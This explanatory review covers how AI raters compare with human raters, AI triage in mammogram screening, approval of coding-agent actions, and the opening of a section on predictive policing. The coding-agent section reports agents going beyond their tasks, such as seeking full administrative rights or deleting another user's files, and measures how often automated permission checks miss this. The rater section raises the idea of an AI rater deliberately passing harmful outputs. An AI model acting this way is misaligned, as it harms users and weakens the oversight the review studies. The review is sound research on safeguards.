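These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Still, the most natural explanation is that people followed the suggestions. With both models, the assisted groups' accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong. If those groups had just contained worse raters, one would expect lower accuracy on every kind of item.

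Help improved raters' accuracy on some tasks. Both methods raised it by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. These questions relied on laws and medical sources that ordinary raters would not know, so a suggestion from a better-informed model was useful.

### Why fact-checking went better

The first study succeeded partly because people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, scoring 71.3% against the AI's 60.5%. In Xu and colleagues' study, the human majority scored 35.2% on the low-confidence items, while the AI scored 37.7%. Many of these items were hard for both, so handing them to people did not help. Shi and colleagues found a large opportunity for improvement, but the confidence scores could not be used to identify where it was.

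The AI rater in the first study also did only one kind of task, which its developers had trained it for, and its confidence closely tracked its accuracy. A single confidence cut-off has a consistent meaning there, but it means much less across science questions, household robots and hidden sabotage, where a model may be wrong at 90% confidence on one task and right at 60% on another.

Search tools probably mattered as well. A rater can check a quotation from a web page without trusting the AI that found it. The assistants in Shi and colleagues' study could not search the web. On a set of difficult factual questions, top-3 assistance lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points. The suggestions included a wrong answer and a reason to believe it, but no source that people could check.

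Routing helped somewhat on factual questions in all three studies. In the second, it raised accuracy on them from 86.7% to 88.3%, though that is only three more correct answers. In the third, pairing people with Sonnet raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, but pairing them with Gemini, which already scored 89.2%, brought no clear gain. Sending people the AI's doubtful answers therefore seems a sensible way to check facts, but it helps less as the AI gets better.

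All three studies recruited their raters online. Specialists might do far better on graduate-level science, and security staff might be better at recognising sabotage. Xu and colleagues also let unaided participants use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them entirely. Some of the errors attributed to people may therefore have come from AI, which would make people look less useful than they are. However, the models were not the strongest available by late 2026, and a better one would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

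### Should people keep doing this work?

There is a strong case for using AI raters alone, because they were more accurate on average than the human majority in all three studies and are much easier to scale. Shi and colleagues rejected several tests because models had nearly mastered them, including one on finding hidden flaws in computer code, where a model scored 95.8%. Their results therefore come from tasks chosen to leave room for human help, and understate how often AI can manage without it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that if AI alone consistently beats teams of people and AI, which they call "the default trajectory", there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions.

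They still expect people to be necessary, and give three reasons. The first is that people and AI may continue to have different weaknesses, which would make a mixed team harder to fool. Shi and colleagues' results support this. Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either shared with the human raters. A perfect router would have scored 74.9% choosing between the two models and 78–79% choosing between one model and people, even though people were less accurate overall. A second AI is therefore not a full substitute for a human opinion.

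The second reason concerns values. Jain and colleagues argue that on questions about what people want, people are right by definition. This is true of people as a whole, or of someone judging their own preferences, but much less true of a stranger hired to guess them. When Shi and colleagues asked raters which of two replies a user had preferred, the raters matched the user's choice 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%. Both results are close to the roughly 50% that guessing would give, and the raters had not seen the earlier conversation. Still, companies that want to know what users value should ask those users rather than assume that any human rater can speak for them.

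The third reason for keeping people involved is trust. A capable AI rater might deliberately pass harmful outputs, and society has more experience guarding against dishonest people than dishonest machines. This is the strongest reason because it applies even if the AI is more accurate on average. Guarding against a dishonest AI rater also requires a different division of work from the one these studies tested. A rater that consistently approved the same harmful output would appear fully confident, so to catch it, people would need to audit a sample that includes its most confident ratings.

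## Breast-cancer screening with AI triage

Breast-cancer screening programmes can count many of their own mistakes, because a cancer that radiologists overlook usually keeps growing until someone notices it, whereas a rater's mistake in passing a chatbot's statement may never be discovered. The programmes are short of radiologists and have huge numbers of scans to read, fewer than 1% of them from women with cancer. Researchers in several countries have used these programmes to test whether software can determine how much human attention each scan needs.

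### How screening programmes count their mistakes

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each one independently, which is known as double reading. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. In Norway in 2024, of every 1,000 women screened, about 72 had their scans discussed at a consensus meeting, 32 were recalled, and six had cancer (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

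An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram and the readers missed them, while others grew later. Programmes use them to calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

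Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall for further tests. At 98.5% specificity, 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer have a false alarm.

### The MASAI trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

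In the AI group, commercial software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) add in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that radiologists saw these marks only for scores of 8 and above, and that they recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

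About 90% of the women had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out at 1.1 readings per woman (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) instead of two, or 45% fewer, close to the trial's reported 44%. Reading time probably fell by less, because the scans that still get two readers are the most suspicious and tend to take longest.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
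|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a 95% interval of 9% to 51% for that increase. The trial changed the number of readers and added the marks at the same time, so it can't show which change led to the extra detections. The marks are the more likely cause, since removing a reader should not by itself reveal more cancers. Sorting may have helped too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

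### Why the 12% fall in interval cancers is not established

A method that saves almost half the readings is worth having even if it is only as good as the old one, so MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Researchers in such a trial decide beforehand how much worse a result they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. The margin in MASAI was 20% more interval cancers.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper end of that interval was below 1.20. But the interval is compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about six fewer to three more per 10,000 women. The p-value was 0.41, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about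 four times in ten.

The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes it that way. Much of the coverage presented it as a finding. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, which is true of the women in the trial but may not hold for anyone else. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presented the fall as a general effect, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases".

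The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as description only. The counts are encouraging, but they subdivide an overall difference in interval cancers that could itself be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031).

### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

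German researchers tested a different division of the work in a study called PRAIM. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, and the software, made by the German company Vara, helped in two ways:

- It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This applied to 56.7% of them.
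- For the most suspicious 1.5%, it acted as a safety net. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

The safety net shows its alert after the radiologist has reached a verdict, much like the text projects in which annotators choose a label before seeing the model's. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted turned out to have cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, although the other reader might have caught some of these cancers.

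The normal tags saved time. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged scan and 30 seconds for an unclassified one. In the group read with AI, radiologists still sent 8,032 scans tagged normal to a consensus meeting, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

The tags might also make radiologists less alert. The software analysed the control group's scans too, without showing anyone the results. Among scans it rated normal, radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 in the control group and 1.3 in the AI group. These rates are based on only 45 cancers and are not adjusted for other differences between the groups, and radiologists with AI recalled a slightly larger share of these women. The difference is still worth checking in a larger sample, since the obvious weakness of this design is that radiologists may trust the tag.

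PRAIM's main result is that AI support raised the detection rate by 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without raising the recall rate. Unlike in MASAI, the radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they used it more for easy cases. The software rated 59.4% of scans normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data so that the groups matched on the software's rating and on which radiologists had read the scans, and this changed the result substantially.

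| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Without the adjustment, the gain in detection is less than half as large, and there are extra recalls. It makes sense that the adjustment raises the gain in detection, because a group with easier scans should contain fewer cancers. The result also held up in many checks, including a placebo analysis that found almost no difference where none was expected. But weighting can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded, and some of the researchers worked for Vara. PRAIM is good evidence that the arrangement works in ordinary clinics, but weaker evidence than MASAI of how much it helps.

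### An extra reading in Britain

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen used AI to check mammograms after people had read them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women. Two people read each woman's mammograms in the usual way, and a program called Mia read them too. Whenever Mia recommended a recall and the human readers had not, the readers saw its result and looked again.

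This happened for 1,345 women, or 12.4%. The readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds. Based on the recorded times, finding each extra cancer required roughly an hour of review for each participating reader, plus five recall appointments.

The researchers used the same data to simulate ways to offset this extra work. In their main design, the first reader's decision stands if neither that reader nor the AI flags the scan for recall. Otherwise a second person reads the scan as usual. The extra check stays in place. The AI is set to be more sensitive when it replaces the second reader than when it flags scans for the extra check, so it clears fewer scans. This design would find 10.4% more cancers with about the same number of recalls. It would save 31% of human readings if one person handled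 each disputed case, 25% if two did and 19% if three did.

De Vries and colleagues compared 17 designs. One that omitted the extra check would have cut readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2% while finding every cancer that routine reading found. A clinic can therefore choose between finding more cancers and saving more work.

Only the extra check was used in practice. The simulated savings assume that first readers would be just as careful if they knew there might be no second reader. About a tenth of the mammograms also fell outside Mia's intended use, so it couldn't read them, and the benefits across all women attending screening would be smaller.

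### Why triage saves work and replacing a reader may not

Time saved on reading mammograms can be lost elsewhere in the programme, such as in assessing recalled women. Hovda and colleagues estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI for every mammogram in Norway would cut reading from 9% to 4.5% of radiologists' working time at the country's breast centres. Assessing a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour, compared with about a minute to read a mammogram.

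On those figures, dropping one reader saves 1,000 minutes per 1,000 women, the same time as 17 recall appointments. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 4.9% would therefore cancel the saving. Hovda and colleagues deliberately used a generous estimate of one minute per reading. At the average they measured, 41 seconds, 11 extra recalls per 1,000 women would cancel the saving.

MASAI easily passes this test. In its early results, which Sossavi and colleagues include in their tables, the recall rate was 2.15% with AI and 2.04% without. For every 1,000 women, the AI group needed about 880 fewer minutes of reading at Norwegian speeds and about one more recall appointment.

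Consensus meetings can also add back some of the work that AI saves. When AI replaces the second reader, a person has to settle every disagreement between the AI and the remaining radiologist. Hovda and colleagues allowed five minutes for each discussion, with two or three radiologists present. At that rate, 80 extra discussions per 1,000 women would use up the whole saving. The number of extra discussions depends on the AI's threshold. In a simulation for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that replacing the second reader with Google's system reduced reading time by 32%, well short of half.

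Triage avoids most of these disagreements because the software sorts the scans before anyone reads them. A low-risk scan has one reader, and no second opinion to conflict with. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found the pattern one would expect:

| Compared with standard reading | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | +2% (−2% to +7%) | −11% (−18% to −4%) |
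| AI replaces a reader | −2% (−8% to +5%) | +12% (−10% to +39%) |

Triage also cut initial readings by 44–70%. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI can also work. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists and recalled slightly fewer women. But the results of replacement depend more than those of triage on the AI's threshold and on how the clinic settles disagreements.

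The meta-analysis found no clear gain in detection, whereas MASAI, PRAIM and GEMINI each found one. This is probably because 11 of the 13 studies in the meta-analysis used past records. When AI flags a suspected cancer on an old mammogram that both readers passed, researchers can't know whether further tests would have confirmed it, because the woman wasn't recalled at the time. Studies of past records are therefore better at measuring saved work than extra cancers detected.

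Some triage designs go further than MASAI and let the software clear scans without anyone reading them. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this with 114,229 American mammograms and an open-source model. A threshold that removed 75% of the caseload would have cleared 223 women with cancer, 141 of whom radiologists had caught. A stricter threshold that removed 36% would have cleared 49 women with cancer, 30 of whom radiologists had caught.

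The researchers estimate no net increase in missed cancers at the stricter threshold, but only by assuming that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find 30% of the cancers they otherwise miss. They chose that figure for illustration. Without that assumption, removing a third of the work would mean 30 missed cancers, which is a good argument for keeping one human reader.

### Why advice alone often gains less

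In a triage system, the software determines who reads a scan. If it only gives advice, the radiologist has to judge how much weight to give that advice, which is difficult. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI model's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

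The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the model's and slowed the radiologists down by about 4%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Having the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Two opposite effects lay behind the flat average. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates:

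log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is also on a log scale. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would give each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1) and count only what the AI added to their own reading. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own view, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

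Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 30%. Its prediction adds no information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence would see that it triples the chance from 10% to 30%, and giving it full weight would raise their estimate to 62%. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate rises to about 40%. The low weight on the AI's prediction reduces this error, but it also means radiologists benefit less from good predictions.

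Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. This fits the wider finding that people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. The AI model dates from 2019, and the experiment did not test whether training the radiologists would help. But a better model would not stop radiologists from treating its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence when both are based on the same image.

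An eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham found automation bias in mammogram reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the program missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy.

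Wrong marks did less harm than missed cancers. Where the program marked a healthy breast, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they were able to dismiss a mark they could inspect. They also looked at the missed cancers almost as often with AI as without it, at 0.44 fixations per second against 0.47. This suggests that AI mainly changed how they judged what they saw, not how much they looked at. The study was a small pilot, all the readers used AI second, and the program missed far more cancers in this test set than it would in normal practice. The 32-point fall therefore applies only to cancers that the software misses, and is weak evidence of the average effect.

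The chest radiologists gave too little weight to a number on the screen, while the mammogram readers relied too much on the absence of a mark. These results can be reconciled because a number prompts readers to weigh it against their own opinion, whereas an unmarked image gives them no stated judgement to question.

Trust in AI can also change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned the software was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of missed clots.

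Thomas Dratsch, who led an earlier experiment on automation bias in mammography, suggested in a press release from the radiological society RSNA that clinics could show the probability behind each AI output, teach users how the system reaches its outputs and make them feel accountable for their decisions. The first two resemble remedies that made no significant difference in the pooled experiments on people and AI. Delaying the advice, as PRAIM's safety net does, looks more promising. The MASAI trial's results already include the effects of any automation bias among its radiologists, which is a major advantage of testing the whole arrangement on real patients.

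### What is still unsettled

Screening is meant to prevent deaths, but MASAI has so far reported only on cancers found at screening and in the two years afterwards. Any effect on deaths will take much longer to appear. Interval cancers are a useful early sign because they tend to be aggressive, but for these the trial has shown only that AI-supported reading is not much worse than standard reading.

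It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed to be found. Overdiagnosis means detecting a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, and it leads to treatment that does only harm. MASAI's sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless chance hid a much larger reduction, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have mattered, but detecting either kind raises the measured sensitivity.

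Lund University describes the extra cancers in MASAI as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind that screening is supposed to catch. In PRAIM, there was one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that often never becomes dangerous. PRAIM's increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

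Later screening rounds should help show whether AI finds dangerous cancers sooner or mainly finds harmless ones. In the first case, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening, especially large ones. In the second, the next round's results should be similar in both groups. The groups may be hard to compare, though, because many Swedish regions have already started using AI for everyone. Later rounds would also show whether radiologists keep their own skills, which is a reasonable worry because researchers have reported a loss of skill among endoscopists.

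MASAI tested one AI program in one country, and it saved radiologists' time by removing the second reader for some mammograms. American screening programmes generally use one radiologist per mammogram, so the same rule would save them no time, though they might still find more cancers. In South Korea, which also uses single readers, the AI-STREAM study found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without.

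A threshold that works in one clinic may not work in another, or even in the same clinic later. In Aberdeen, Mia flagged 14.6% of women for recall, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of new software in the X-ray machines. Mia's maker had advised recalibrating it first, but there was no time. Researchers who ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites also found that it needed new thresholds, because the scans differed from the earlier data. Programmes that adopt AI triage will have to check the scores on their own scans, and again whenever the equipment changes.

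## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's behalf. If a developer asks it to fix a login page, it reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands and tests, and repeats this until the page works. Widely used agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They act on real machines, so a mistake can delete a colleague's work or put private code on a public website. As in breast screening, reviewers have to find a few harmful cases among many harmless ones. But the person reviewing an agent's actions is usually busy with something else and wants the agent to keep working.

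### Why the tools asked, and why people stopped reading

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Code's original approval rule. The agent could read files freely, but it needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Most users were developers, so Anthropic expected them to understand a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, users showed "approval fatigue", paying less attention to each request as they received more of them.

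In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work, which is more informative. They may have rejected plans because they disliked the approach rather than because they saw a danger, but the rejections clearly show that they were reading the plans.

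Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because most people don't like to admit being careless.

Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it gave a script's name but not what the script would do.

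Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work instead of approving each step.

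That may be right, but it doesn't show that they prevent more harm. People interrupted most often to supply missing information or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the files.

### Limited workspaces and automatic checks

Limiting what an agent can reach can reduce the number of approval requests. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, a closed-off workspace whose limits the operating system enforces. The agent can change files in the project folder and connect to approved sites without asking, but it needs permission to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's own use, this cut requests by 84%. OpenAI runs Codex in-house in a similar way and requires approval for unfamiliar internet addresses. A sandbox works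 however tired the user is, but some jobs, such as updating a live website, require the agent to leave it.

Anthropic's "auto mode", introduced in March 2026, has a second AI model check actions in place of the user:

1. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check.
2. For most other actions, the model gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning before it answers.
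4. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and the user decides.

Anthropic tested this two-stage check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second check also raised the share of missed overreach from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real attempts to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 were also cases that somebody had refused or flagged afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

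*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. Of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which rejected seven. The agent found another way forward after four of those rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the agent would have asked 720 times. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, so its false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.9%. It missed 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped.

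By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. A careful person who reviews every request and catches 80% of the harmful ones stops 16 of them in 83 hours. If a filter first flags 85% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, the same person reviews only the 316 flagged requests (17 harmful and 299 harmless) and stops about 14 harmful ones in 2.6 hours.

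| | Requests a person reads | Hours | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything | 10,000 | 83 | 16 |
| Filter, then person | 316 | 2.6 | 14 |
| Filter alone | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The filter and the person together stop 68% of the harmful requests (0.85 × 0.80). This is safer than having the person read every request only if reading them all would lower the person's catch rate below 68%. If the person were equally attentive either way, adding the filter would let more harmful requests through, because nobody would see the three it missed.

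Reviewers might pay more attention with a filter, because about one in 19 of the requests it flags is harmful, compared with one in 500 of the original requests.

The filter alone stops the most harm, because a person who reviews the flagged requests can release the 299 harmless ones but also releases three or four harmful ones by mistake. Claude Code and Codex mostly avoid such mistakes by letting the block stand while the agent tries something else. A false alarm then usually requires another attempt from the agent and nothing from the user.

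### How many harmful requests people catch

The 80% catch rate looks optimistic. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

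Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in this comparison. Still, these reasons don't easily explain such a large gap.

The people also added little to the filter. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so they could have corrected it on about 0.6% of commands.

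Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A filter showed another group only ten actions, including all seven that went beyond the task, and this group blocked 53.9% of the seven. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

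A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things, and blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

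### When the filter shares the agent's blind spots

A filter built from a similar model may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that language models judge an action as safer when they believe they took it themselves, especially if they have only just produced it. Anthropic's filter is partly protected against this because it is a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway it.

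A separate model that checks the agent's actions may still lack the same information the agent lacks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three products on deliberately vague requests. In one request, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted, but the agent tried to delete someone else's and the check approved it.

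Across such tasks, the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went too far. These rates are much higher than the developers' own figures, mainly because the tests depended on unstated limits. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule that the action broke was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model did not reliably help.

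The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the checks judge the same actions again.

| | Excessive actions missed: vague request | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: vague request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for vague requests differ slightly from the first run because the checks give inconsistent results. Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

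Stating the limits helped even more than the checks did. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits included, none attempted an excessive action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, and real users will sometimes forget one. But writing "only my own files" takes a few seconds and prevents the mistake, so users don't have to rely on someone catching it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

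### Which actions should still need a person

Users know what they meant, so their approval is most valuable when their wishes are unclear and a mistake would have serious consequences. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer, are the clearest case. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. At 30 seconds each, a person could review all 80 in 40 minutes, including those the filter had approved.

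Actions that are hard to undo deserve the same treatment, even if they are reversible in principle. Restoring a deleted customer database from a backup, for example, may take days. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also designed auto mode never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

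An agent's request that goes beyond its task is a warning sign even when the action looks routine. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, about two thirds were less willing to approve deletions or requests that didn't fit the task, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

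Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the experiments support it. Laws that require human oversight will achieve little if people comply by clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day.

The remaining requests also need to explain what will happen. Suppose an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the report from raw invoices that the user had said not to share. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions:

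- With an ordinary short request, people approved 55% of the unsafe actions.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%.
- With the same facts and a sentence stating the combined effect, they approved 24.2%.

The difference between the log and the version with the summary could be due to chance, but both were much better than the ordinary short request. They also took longer to read, with a median of 39 seconds for the log and 33 for the version with the summary, against 16 for the short request. Reviewers can spend that long on a few dozen important decisions a week. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work.

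## Predictive policing: decisions that produce their own data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crimes will happen next, or who will commit them, and police departments use the forecasts to direct their officers. What the officers find is added to the records, which shape the next forecasts. Police learn very little about what happens on streets they don't patrol, so a false pattern can survive even if every record is accurate.

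### How place-based prediction works

Place-based systems forecast where crime will occur, and person-based systems forecast who will be involved. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the term "predictive policing" caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. Crime clusters in a small number of places, and strong evidence supports hot spots policing, the older practice of concentrating patrols there. Forecasting software was meant to find those places more precisely.

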